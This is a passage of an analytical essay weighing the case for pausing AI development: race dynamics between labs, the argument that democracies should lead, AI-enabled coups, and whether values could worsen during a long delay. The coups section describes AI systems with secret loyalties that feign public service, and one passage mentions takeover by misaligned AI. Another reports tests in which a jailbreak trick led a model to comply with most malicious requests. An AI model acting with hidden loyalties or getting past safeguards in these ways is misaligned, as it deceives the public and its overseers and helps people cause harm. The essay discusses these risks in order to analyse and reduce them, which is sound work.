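If destruction is certain, nobody has a reason to build. If the risk is 50%, the best choice is to do what the rival does. With Grace's numbers, building is always the better choice when the risk is below 45% and never when it is above 90%.

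Grace stresses that she invented these payoffs. A longtermist would object that extinction is a far greater loss than ten units. If the loss is 1,000 units, building while the rival holds back makes sense only when the risk is below about 0.9%. But the 90% threshold for building when the rival builds does not change, because in this game a rival who builds creates the whole danger and holding back does nothing to prevent extinction. Grace's reply is therefore strong against starting a race but much weaker against someone who believes that careless developers will continue regardless, unless a second project would add to the danger.

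Grace also doubts that being careful makes much difference if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Suppose the risk is 95% with the careful developer and 97% with the careless one. Losing the lead then raises the risk by two percentage points instead of 20. Two points still matter a great deal to a longtermist. Grace reports that her friends give a similar answer, saying that so much is at stake in the few futures where humanity survives that it matters who wins. Some of them mean that their own side has better values, which is a different argument from safety.

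Grace replies that a developer can make the future safer without winning. She built a spreadsheet model in which two players divide their effort between safety and speed, and she finds that the careful player should put everything into safety even in a case that looks favourable to racing. In that case, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. The rival puts no effort into safety and is somewhat more likely to waste a good outcome. Putting everything into safety lowers the careful player's chance of winning from 50% to zero, but half the benefit of its safety work reaches the rival.

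By a rough calculation, if the careful player races flat out, the world can expect about 84% of the value of the best outcome. If it works only on safety, the rival wins, but its research halves both 7% risks and the expected value rises to about 88%. The two strategies have equal expected value when about 18% of the research's benefit reaches the rival. So working only on safety can be better even if the rival isn't very cooperative, as long as the rival uses at least some of the research. Careless developers will presumably adopt methods that are cheap or that improve their products. They are less likely to adopt methods that delay them for months, which are the ones for which a careful leader matters most.

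### Slowing the followers as well

A pause by the leader may also slow the developers behind it if they rely on its discoveries. Grace suggests that AI companies could slow one another by publishing less of the research that others find useful. Leo Szilárd and other physicists similarly arranged in the 1940s to withhold nuclear research that might have helped Germany.

Suppose the careless developer in the example works a third more slowly without help from the leader. Its remaining six months of work then take nine, so it catches up with a careful developer that has paused for nine months. But a pause only stops the leader from making new discoveries, and a follower six months behind may be able to catch up using only what the leader has already published or put on sale. To slow the follower down, the leader would need to have kept its methods secret before the pause. Overtaking the leader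 is harder, because the follower then has to make its own discoveries.

Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up a little over two years after the leader stopped. He expects methods to improve more slowly if a pause reduces total AI research and the computing power available for experiments, though AI that can do research might speed up progress.

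Grace argues more broadly that slowing down need not depend on anyone's conscience. Governments can restrict the production and sale of chips, funders can withdraw their money, and public disapproval can put people off working in the field. These pressures affect careless companies too. She thinks even ill-informed regulation would probably slow AI, since regulators often hold up whole industries without meaning to. She also points out that countries with quite different cultures have held back from human cloning and altering human genes, with little explicit coordination.

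If a law made both developers in the example pause for nine months, the careful one would keep its six-month lead. It would build first, in October, and the risk would be 11% instead of the 40% if it paused alone. The displacement argument therefore does not count against a slowdown that affects everyone equally. It could still count against a badly drafted law, such as one that covered companies that say they are building AGI but exempted those that call similar systems tools.

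National laws don't bind foreign developers. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could restrain companies within its own borders, but much less so about rival states, which have no government above them. Alexander likewise called China "the biggest problem" for regulation in his original essay. He had concluded by December 2025, in an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), that the effect of AI safety on the race with China was "too small to matter". According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, one of his reasons was that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. This is a good reply to people who oppose ordinary safety rules because of the race, but a pause of many months would be a far greater burden. How long the leads are and whether rival states would slow down together are separate factual questions.

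### An argument every developer can use

Almost any developer can claim to be the careful one, and Alexander's own history of the industry gives some reason to be suspicious of such claims. DeepMind's founders worried about superintelligence. OpenAI's founders also presented their company as a protection against dangerous AI, and Alexander thinks its creation probably started a race with DeepMind. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found Anthropic as a more safety-conscious alternative. The founders of each new company may have been sincere, but each company added a competitor, which tends to shorten leads and leave less room to pause.

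Suppose two developers each put the risk at 20% if they build first and 40% if the other does. Both will refuse a nine-month pause, though at least one of them is wrong about who is safer. Carlsmith describes a country that expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the country has reason to race too. But the rival may hold the same view with the roles reversed, and both would then face a risk of at least 50% when 10% was available.

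Even if this objection is right, some developers are probably safer than others, and it would be a real loss if the safest one fell behind. But a developer's confidence in itself is weak evidence that it is safer, since its competitors are likely to be just as confident. Outsiders need some way to check. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and, in some circumstances, has to submit them to outside reviewers. But Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is still significant. One commenter on Karnofsky's post also complained that the discussion had ignored the financial interests of the people behind the change.

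Those who believe the argument also have a reason to seek a slowdown that includes their rivals. Grace observes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Likewise, a company that sincerely fears losing its lead to careless competitors should want rules that bind those competitors. Anthropic recommends that independent bodies judge the safety of all frontier developers, and that countries harmonise their standards. Some of its critics want it to also say publicly that a general pause is possible and desirable. They argue that the political will for a pause depends partly on what the leading companies tell the public.

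## The argument that democracies should build it first

An authoritarian government could develop AI very carefully. If China's leaders built a superintelligence that did exactly what they wanted, there would be no accident, but one party could then rule its own citizens, and perhaps everyone else, without effective opposition. Some people conclude that democracies must reach transformative AI first, and so must not slow down enough to lose the lead.

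Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the growth model discussed earlier, argues for this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the case in two essays, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). They differ somewhat on how to use the lead.

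### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to be about two years ahead. He expects the greatest danger to come when AI systems start doing AI research themselves and progress speeds up sharply. Developers might then need to stop for six months, or move much of their computing power to alignment research. He thinks a country with a two-year lead could do this, but one with a two-month lead would almost certainly race on. So he wants democracies to build a lead and "cash in" part of it for safety, which is Carlsmith's idea of burning a lead applied to countries.

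Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The Americans would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He thinks an earlier treaty would be unstable, because a country that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. Arms control in the 1980s was safer in this respect, since both sides kept thousands of nuclear weapons and neither could gain much by cheating.

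In 2024, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and restrict its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually even its adversaries would be better off giving up the competition. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. His plan is more ambitious than Aschenbrenner's deal, which would leave authoritarian governments in charge at home.

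Amodei puts more weight on caution in his 2026 essay. He acknowledges a "genuine tension" between taking time to build AI safely and staying ahead of authoritarian states. He proposes to ease it by denying those states chips for a few years, which would give democracies a "buffer" to build more carefully. He doubts that this could work for longer, because China would learn to make its own chips. (In September 2026 he went further and called for a slower pace of development.) In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic likewise hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, and warns that a very close race would push companies to release models sooner and make governments reluctant to regulate them.

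None of these plans requires democracies to go as fast as possible. A country can widen its lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up, and speeding up may not widen the lead at all if the rival can copy the results. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought American laboratories were so insecure that China could easily steal their methods, or even a finished model, in which case faster American progress would mostly mean faster Chinese progress too. Someone who accepts the democracies-first argument may therefore prefer export controls and better security to faster development.

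### National security and the far future

Most people who want the United States to lead in AI are not longtermists. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) compares American and Chinese influence over AI and recommends ways for the United States to shape the technology's effects in its favour. It reports that both countries see AI as potentially decisive for future military advantage. That gives Americans a reason to want the lead even if leading has no effect beyond this century.

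A tyranny that lasted a century and then collapsed would be terrible for the billions of people who lived under it, but it would occupy only a ten-millionth of a billion-year future. The longtermist version of the argument is therefore about who shapes the rest of that future. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an EA Forum post about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), says that dominance in AI could, though it need not, give China a decisive strategic advantage and "control over the galactic future". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* explains that Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

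This version depends on four claims:

1. A modest lead in AI can become dominance over other countries.
2. The values of the dominant country then shape the long run.
3. Liberal values make for a much better future than authoritarian ones.
4. Delay changes who gets the lead.

Aschenbrenner supports the first claim with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year would then be worth at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. He thinks even a few months' lead might be decisive if AI improved fast enough. The leader might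 be able to disable a rival's nuclear forces by finding its submarines and sending swarms of tiny drones against its missiles. Amodei is less sure that nuclear deterrence would fail, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

The Gulf War also shows that victory does not always bring control of the defeated country, since the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that a partial advantage in AI will not make wars easy or quick victories predictable, and cites Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example of misplaced confidence. An OpenAI paper on international security says that broad technological advances and long-run economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. That suggests a lead in AI would have to spread through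 factories and armies before it brought dominance, although Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed this up. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* says neither the United States nor China is likely to gain a lead large enough to spread its values worldwide for long without challenge.

Amodei replies that AI could entrench tyranny even if no country controlled the world. Several powers with advanced AI might each repress their own people while being unable to conquer one another, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. But if some of the powers were democracies, only part of the future would be lost.

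The second claim relies on lock-in. A ruler whose police and soldiers were AI systems would have little to fear from a revolt, and could use surveillance and accurate lie detection to find opponents early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime could ensure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones, and could in effect store and copy itself. These points do not settle whether such a regime would last for millions of years.

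On the third claim, Aschenbrenner says he believes in freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are. He argues that a free society can experiment and correct its mistakes, whereas a dictator with superintelligence could make a mistake permanent. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that markets under democratic government are the institutions most likely to arrive at good outcomes in the far future, even after AI and space settlement transform the economy. They say Marx identified real problems in early industrial societies but failed to foresee how liberal institutions would respond, for example by creating the welfare state.

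Goldstein and Salib argue for liberal institutions, not for a race, and they accept that those institutions may need radical changes. For instance, elections would be hard to run if AI voters could copy themselves. The case for liberalism also doesn't establish how much worse a Chinese-led future would be. The EA Forum poster, who isn't American, wonders whether supporting the United States partly reflects having American friends and a similar culture.

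Amodei supports the fourth claim by arguing that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies slowed down, and he sees no way to make them stop. As with companies, much depends on whether the pause is shorter than the democracies' lead. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

### Multiplying the links

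The argument needs all four claims, so the expected loss from delay is the product of the numbers assigned to them. The table gives two sets of invented numbers. Each number assumes that the steps above it have happened and that humanity has avoided an existential catastrophe from AI itself.

| Step | Confident advocate | Doubtful advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of an authoritarian lead because of the delay | 40 points | 10 points |
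| Chance that this lead becomes dominance | 90% | 50% |
| Chance that the winner's values then shape the long run | 90% | 50% |
| Share of the future's value lost under those values | 90% | 50% |
| Expected share of the future's value lost to the delay | 29% | 1.25% |

Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80% without a delay. On the confident numbers, a delay would be a mistake even if it removed all risk of catastrophe, because a guaranteed 71% of the future's value is worse than an 80% chance of all of it. On the doubtful numbers, a delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance to just over 81%.

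None of the doubtful advocate's numbers is especially low, but together they make the loss about 23 times smaller. That loss is still far larger than the loss from settling space a few years later. It would outweigh the benefit of a delay that added almost no safety, but it would be far smaller than the benefit of a long pause that cut the risk by ten percentage points. The probabilities of the steps may also be correlated. For example, very rapid AI progress would make it more likely both that a lead turns into dominance and that the winner can entrench its rule.

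### Seizure of power inside the leading state

The comparison so far assumes that a democracy that builds advanced AI first will remain a democracy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that a small group, or even one person, could use it to seize power, including in an established democracy. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do this.

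They describe three dangers. AI workers could be loyal to the head of an institution instead of to the law, so the head would not need to win over soldiers and civil servants. AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the public while working for someone else. In summarising the report, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that an entire AI workforce might come from a few compromised systems. Finally, a few officials or executives could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines a company executive and a few trusted researchers who get unrestricted access to the company's next system and gradually use it to consolidate their power.

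Amodei accepts much of this objection. Of the groups that might use AI to seize power, he worries most about the CCP, but he ranks democracies second and AI companies fourth. He admits it is awkward for the head of an AI company to say so. Democracies have laws to stop their armies and intelligence services from turning on citizens, but these safeguards also rely on the fact that such abuse normally requires many people to cooperate, and AI tools need very few people to operate them.

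He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their authoritarian adversaries. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and wants strict oversight of autonomous weapons so that a handful of people can't operate a drone army alone. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several groups access to the most advanced ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider.

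Some of these safeguards conflict with protecting the lead. Aschenbrenner wants laboratories to lock down their secrets and work with the intelligence services. That would make theft harder, but it could also let fewer outsiders see what a project's leaders were doing. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on how the arrival of AGI might go wrong, discusses the same trade-off. It focuses especially on the danger of concentrated power, and argues that oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens should have powerful AI systems of their own. But it also argues that the United States and its allies should keep their lead, because a world dominated by China's present regime would not be free.

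If this objection is right, a democratic victory would be less valuable but not worthless. Suppose a future under authoritarian values would be half as good as one under liberal values. If one in five democratic victories ended in a coup with results as bad as an authoritarian victory, the advantage of a democratic victory would fall from 50% to 40% of the value of a liberal future. If a hurried and secretive project raised the chance of a coup to one in two, the advantage would fall to 25%.

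A country could also stop being democratic before transformative AI arrives. Amodei notes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. China could liberalise, although he recalls that American policymakers once wrongly expected trade to bring this about. It is reasonable to assume that the United States and China will keep their present forms of government over a delay of a few months. That assumption is much weaker over several decades, which also weakens the case for giving the lead to whichever country is democratic today.

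### Compared with misaligned AI

The winner's values matter only if the winner can control what it builds. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente strategy is fundamentally flawed whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and that it works against American national security interests. Many opponents of racing are more concerned with the difference between any human-led future and one that humans do not control. People in both the United States and China care about their families, their health and avoiding pain. An AI system with goals of its own might preserve nothing that either side cares about.

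How much extra risk a democracy should accept to win depends on how bad the alternative is. Suppose waiting would certainly give China the lead but leave an 80% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. If a Chinese-led future would be 90% as good as an American-led one, racing is better only if it keeps that chance above 72%. If it would be only 30% as good, the chance need only stay above 24%. A longtermist who thinks authoritarian rule would ruin the future can therefore accept enormous risks to prevent it, while one who expects most human governments to produce a fairly good future should accept very little extra risk.

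Advocates reply that a democratic lead would also reduce the risk of misaligned AI, because a leader with a comfortable margin has time to be careful. They also doubt that Chinese developers would be as safe. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites tests in which an American government centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards. In those tests, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

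These figures are only indirect evidence about misalignment, since a model that readily helps criminals may not have dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic also competes with the companies it criticises. The reply also holds only if democracies gain a comfortable lead. If trying to gain one produces a close race instead, both sides will have less time for safety, as Aschenbrenner and Anthropic themselves warn.

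### Whether China is racing

Aschenbrenner's argument depended in part on his 2024 prediction that China would make an all-out effort when it saw AI companies earning huge sums and AI systems starting to automate software engineering. He wrote about what would happen once the CCP "wakes up to AGI", but admitted that he did not know its intentions.

China's public position is that AI should not be a contest between political systems. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government said all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their social system, and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. But according to Anthropic, Beijing and Washington both treat AI in their statements as a competition for strategic advantage. Chinese military strategists hope to use AI to catch up with American forces and eventually surpass them. Anthropic also describes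 a Chinese government programme, AI+, that prioritises using AI throughout the economy and the state.

This account comes from a company that wants tighter export controls, but it is plausible and fits with China's diplomatic statements better than it may seem to. A government can want a modern army, widespread use of AI and an end to American restrictions without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

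Some critics think talk of a race could help to create one. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that countries failed to deal adequately with existential threats in the twentieth century because they put national security ahead of the security of humanity. The magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's picture of democracies battling autocracies "childlike" and "Manichean". Aschenbrenner would presumably answer that the commercial and military value of AI will be obvious to Beijing whatever Americans say.

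Anthropic says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest for advantage. That picture may well be more realistic, and it still gives democracies reasons to want the lead. But it weakens the longtermist argument, because a country that lost the lead during a pause might later win it back. Amodei worries that it could not, since each generation of AI can help design the next and the leader might keep pulling further ahead. If he is right, the longtermist case against delay is much stronger.

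## The argument that values may be worse after a delay

A country can keep its lead in AI through a long delay and still change so much that winning does little good. Its government may become less free and its people's beliefs may change, and the same can happen to its rivals. If these changes are mostly for the worse, and if the builders of transformative AI can make their own values last, a delay could lower the value of the future even while it makes the technology safer.

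### Another Cultural Revolution

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes about AI and philosophy, raised this worry in an online exchange in 2019. He had once thought that if the world agreed to delay, people could spend centuries or even millennia working out how to build an aligned superintelligence, while moral philosophy gradually improved. He later doubted this because moral change seemed to him to follow unstable social forces that nobody understands well. His father had lived through China's Cultural Revolution and used to tell him to watch for the next one. Dai had thought it crazy to expect anything similar in the West, but no longer did.

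During a long delay, the world would know how to build AGI but choose not to. Dai feared that a society going through another Cultural Revolution would end the delay. It might build superintelligence as fast as it could to make its values permanent, even at a greater risk of catastrophe.

Dai's opponent thought moral change was more predictable. On this view, societies tend to turn against slavery, torture and racism and to accept gay people as they get richer, and they will probably ban meat from animals once artificial meat is cheap and tasty. The opponent accepted that another Cultural Revolution could happen, but expected the longer trends to resume afterwards. Dai replied that this would not help if the revolutionaries had already built superintelligence, and that new technology might also keep such a movement in power for longer than in the past. His opponent granted that the danger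 was plausible and important, but doubted that the world would ever delay AI for so long.

Dai cited the economist Timur Kuran's work on preference falsification to explain how a swing might start. Preference falsification means professing views you don't hold because you fear the consequences of honesty. When many people do this, a committed minority can appear to have almost everyone on its side. Dai thought people also compete to display virtue, and that social media and a weaker sense of outside threats make this competition more likely to get out of control. Which virtue they compete over is largely a historical accident. Theories based on wealth can therefore miss the largest changes, such as Russia and China turning communist while they were very poor.

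Outside pressure can eventually change sincere beliefs too. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of the Mormon Church, which treated polygamy as a defining practice until the American government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A regime that imposed its ideology for a few decades might likewise leave behind a population that believed in it.

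Nobody has measured how often such swings occur. If Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China count as three cases among about ten major powers in the twentieth century, the rate is very roughly three in a thousand country-years, or 0.3% a year for each country. Not all of these regimes would have broken an agreement on AI, so the relevant rate may be much lower.

### Democratic decline

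Values can also lose power without a revolution, if elected governments gradually free themselves from courts, parliaments and the press. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg tracks this with ratings from thousands of scholars and other experts. Its newest report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), compares 2005 with 2025, so it also shows what a twenty-year delay begun in 2005 would have meant.

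| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people living in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share living in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |
| Countries becoming less democratic | 12 | 44 |
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |

For the average person in the world, democracy is back to its 1978 level. A measure that weights countries by the size of their economies may better reflect who could afford to build advanced AI. That measure, which runs from 0 to 1, has fallen by over 36% from its peak of 0.60 in 2000. Much of the latest fall comes from the United States, which, for the first time in over 50 years, Nord and colleagues don't count as a liberal democracy. They find that Congress's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, though American elections remain largely unaffected so far.

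One country can move the totals a long way. The previous edition of the report put just under 12% of people in liberal democracies, according to Democracy Without Borders. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so its change of category accounts for most of the drop to 7%. (V-Dem recalculates its whole series every year, so small differences between editions may only reflect revisions.)

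These figures are the best evidence that a delay of ordinary length could leave AI under less liberal control. But they measure institutions, and people's values may have moved in the opposite direction. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, which finds that as societies industrialise and then move to a knowledge-based economy, people generally shift from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to self-expression. Most non-democracies now at least pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago.

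Democratic decline can also reverse. Nord and colleagues report that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed, and that ten of the 18 countries now becoming more democratic are recovering from a recent decline. The global level of democracy rose for decades after 1978 and then fell back, so the fall since 2005 is a poor guide to the next twenty years. Nord and colleagues also find that the United States is less democratic now than at any time since 1965, so someone who wants liberal institutions to shape AI might prefer to delay it and see whether the country recovers first.

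### Birth rates and cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson worries about a slower process, which he calls cultural drift. A company with a dysfunctional culture tends to go bankrupt, and better-run companies take its place. Societies once faced similar tests, but rich, healthy and peaceful ones hardly ever die out, so harmful customs can accumulate. The columnist Ross Douthat explains that Hanson sees birth rates too low to replace the population as a symptom of this drift.

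Hanson expects the result to resemble the fall of Rome. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he predicts that population will fall and innovation will stop in around 50 to 100 years. The descendants of insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would then take hundreds of years to repopulate the Earth and build a new civilisation. If AI were delayed until then, its builders would probably hold the values of those groups, or whatever values their descendants had come to hold.

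Douthat quotes Hanson's estimate that these groups are "doubling every two decades". There are fewer than three million Amish and Haredim today. If three million people kept doubling at that rate, they would number about 100 million after a century and about three billion after two. The rest of the world's population might shrink in the meantime. A speaker on the podcast Clearer Thinking suggests that the coming decline in world population could be as steep as the rise, which took it from two billion to more than eight billion in little over a century. On those assumptions, the insular groups could be a majority in about 200 years.

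That assumes the community doubles ten times in a row, few children leave it, and birth rates within it stay the same. One commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* doubts that fertility in the rest of the world will stay low for long enough. In any case, birth rates can hardly affect the outcome of a twenty-year delay, because almost everyone who would hold power at the end of it is already alive.

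Hanson's argument also concerns whether a culture can sustain itself, which is different from whether its values are good. A society could treat people well and still have too few children to sustain itself. Moral theories also disagree about the birth rate itself. Forethought points out that if American women had never averaged fewer than four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible might consider smaller families a great loss, while others would see the freedom to have fewer children as progress. Forethought also suggests that altruists might have more children and save more money because they care more about the future. In that case, a long delay would favour better values.

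### Policing a long ban

Enforcing a ban could change the governments that enforce it. Carlsmith cites a rate of progress at which better methods halve the computing power a system needs every eight months. If that rate continued, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 after two years, and inspectors could still find a data centre of that size. Even if the ban slowed research so much that each halving took two years, the system would need only about 100 chips after twenty years, and they might fit in a single room.

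To prevent that, governments might have to monitor ordinary computer owners, stop researchers from publishing and search private buildings. Officials could also use these powers against journalists and political opponents. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody has enforced such a ban for decades. But Nord and colleagues find that of 44 governments that are weakening democracy, 32 censor the media, the most common tactic, and 30 repress civil society. Such governments would probably welcome a respectable reason to control what people publish and compute.

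A ban could also give great power to whoever runs it. If only one international agency were allowed to study dangerous systems, a faction that took control of the agency would have a head start on everyone else.

How intrusive a ban must be depends on its design. Limits on the production of advanced chips would enforce much of a ban without anyone reading private files. International inspectors have checked nuclear material for more than half a century without turning the countries they inspect into dictatorships. Advanced AI would give governments better surveillance tools than any chip inspectorate could. A longtermist who fears tyranny therefore has to compare the powers needed to prevent superintelligence with the powers that superintelligence would bring.

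### Whoever breaks the ban

Values could get worse during a delay, but that does not mean they probably will. Suppose a future shaped by whoever holds power in twenty years is equally likely to be 20 percentage points better or 20 points worse than one shaped by today's leaders. Its expected value is the same, so the uncertainty alone gives a longtermist no reason to hurry. The evidence is also too mixed to support a forecast of steady decline. Democracy has been declining for about twenty years, but the abolition of slavery has lasted for well over a century.

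Dai's argument holds despite this objection because a delay could end without the world as a whole deciding to end it. If several governments are able to break a ban, the first to do so gets to build superintelligence. That government will probably be unusually sure of its own values, unusually afraid of its neighbours or unusually careless about risk. Even if nine out of ten governments became wiser during a delay, the tenth could be the one that builds it. The treaty could also hold until the political order that supports it collapses, and the states that emerge could then race one another.

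Suppose ten governments could each build superintelligence, and each has a 0.3% chance a year of falling to a movement that would break the ban and create a worthless future. The chance that some government breaks it is about 3% a year. In Binder's timing rule, this danger adds directly to the background hazard, as a steady loss of value v would. In the earlier example with an ordinary hazard of 0.1%, the best choice is then to build at once. If the chance for each government is only 0.03% a year, the best wait is about 20 years, compared with 46 if nobody would ever break the ban.

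A supporter of delay can reply that the present race selects builders in much the same way, since without a ban the lead tends to go to whoever is most willing to hurry. The argument then depends on whether a future defector would be worse than the likely winner today. Anyone who seized power in one country would also still need chips, researchers and time, while other governments could try to stop them or restart their own projects. A ban that left every country a few weeks from superintelligence would be far more fragile than one that left them all several years away.

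### Two, twenty and two hundred years

In two years, most people keep their beliefs and many leaders stay in office. A single election can still matter a great deal, judging by the latest American figures, but a new ideology has little time to win over a major power. Twenty years is long enough for a new generation of leaders to take office and for changes as large as those since 2005.

After a two-hundred-year delay, nobody alive today would be in charge. If people in 1825 could have built superintelligence and had put it off until now, they would have avoided handing it to governments that allowed slavery and let almost no women vote. But the delay would also have had to last through the years when Hitler, Stalin and Mao were in power.

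The longer people wait, the more they can learn. Dai has illustrated this with a formula in which the chance of having solved a problem after x years is

f(x) = 1 − 1 ÷ 2^(1 + x/10).

The chance of failing to solve a problem starts at one half and halves every ten years. If a good future depends on solving four such problems, the chance of success is f⁴, where f is the chance of solving each one. At the start, that is about 6%. The table combines this formula with the ten governments above. It treats any breach of the ban as a total loss and leaves out other dangers.

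| Length of delay | Chance that all four problems are solved | Chance of success if each government has a 0.3% yearly chance of breaking the ban | Chance of success at 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 years | 59% | 32% | 55% |
| 200 years | almost 100% | 0.2% | 55% |

With the higher chance of a breach, the best delay is about 24 years. With the lower chance, it is about 55 years, which gives an 81% chance of success. In either case, the risk of a breach barely affects a two-year delay, so it is a poor argument against a short pause, but it is a serious objection to a delay of centuries unless the ban is extremely secure.

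### Errors that haste would preserve

Past moral change gives people who favour delay some reason for optimism. Forethought accepts that prevailing views on slavery, civil rights, democracy and the treatment of women have improved over the last few hundred years. If an earlier generation had made its values permanent, it would have preserved wrongs that almost everyone now condemns.

Whether the improvement will continue depends on what caused it. Forethought considers whether industrial societies favour liberal and egalitarian values because those values help their economies. That economic benefit might disappear once AI leaves human labour with no economic value. Forethought gives this as a reason to doubt that moral progress will continue after AGI, but the same reasoning supports delay. Until AGI is built, people's labour still has value, so governments have an economic reason to educate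 them and leave them free. If moral progress depends on those conditions, building AGI soon would cut that progress short.

Another possibility is that liberal values spread in a single wave that could easily have gone differently. If Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, values today might be much more authoritarian. On this account, people who like present values have been lucky, and values could get worse by their standards during a delay. Forethought also warns that we judge the past by modern values, so history will always seem to have been moving towards them.

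Present values may also contain grave errors. Factory farming did not exist in 1900. By 2025 people were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, including some 200 million chickens a day. If chickens can suffer, as seems likely, this is a moral catastrophe. Factory farming is evidence for both sides, since it shows that conduct can become much worse within a century and that people in power today might extend a terrible practice across the galaxy. Chickens cannot campaign for their own freedom as enslaved people and women could, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. Progress on such issues probably depends on other people taking time to think about them.

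The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, now estimates that the future, if humanity survives, will on average achieve only 5–10% of its possible value. If the true figure is 8%, a delay that raised it to 16% would double the value of survival. A delay that put dreadful people in charge could lose at most that 8%, unless they created a future worse than nothing. Someone who thinks present values would already achieve 90% of the possible value has much more to lose from a delay and little to gain.

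Philosophers also disagree about what would count as a decline. On the simplest form of subjectivism, one future is better than another if and only if you prefer it. A large change in values during a delay would then probably make the future worse by your standards, even if the people living after it were delighted. But if there are moral truths to discover, or if you care about what you would want after careful reflection, the change could be an improvement you don't yet recognise. The case for acting before values change is therefore strongest for people who are confident in their present values and don't want to revise them.

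### Why Dai now favours a long pause

Even in 2019, Dai himself thought a long delay might be worth pushing for, because he was pessimistic about building aligned AI more directly. He argued for one at greater length in July 2026, in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026). He contends that humans "aren't safe", and so cannot safely build powerful AI, oversee it or serve as the standard for its values. He thinks people lack a workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and do not realise how bad they are. He also thinks they are easy to manipulate, and that their pursuit of status often discourages careful thought.

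In 2019, largely these same weaknesses made him worry about a delay. But they would also affect anyone who built superintelligence now, and waiting at least gives people a chance to correct them. He is hopeful because humanity has "seemingly, mysteriously, made progress" on such flaws over a very long time. He wants to preserve the conditions in which this progress happened and to prevent anyone from gaining the power to end it permanently.

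In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai gives more specific reasons to expect that a short pause won't be enough. People may need to understand consciousness before they know how to treat AI systems well. Protecting people from persuasion by AI may require an account of how philosophical reasoning works, which could take decades to develop. AGI may also naturally concentrate power in ways that no institution can prevent. He thinks at least one of these problems will probably remain unsolved without a pause of several decades.

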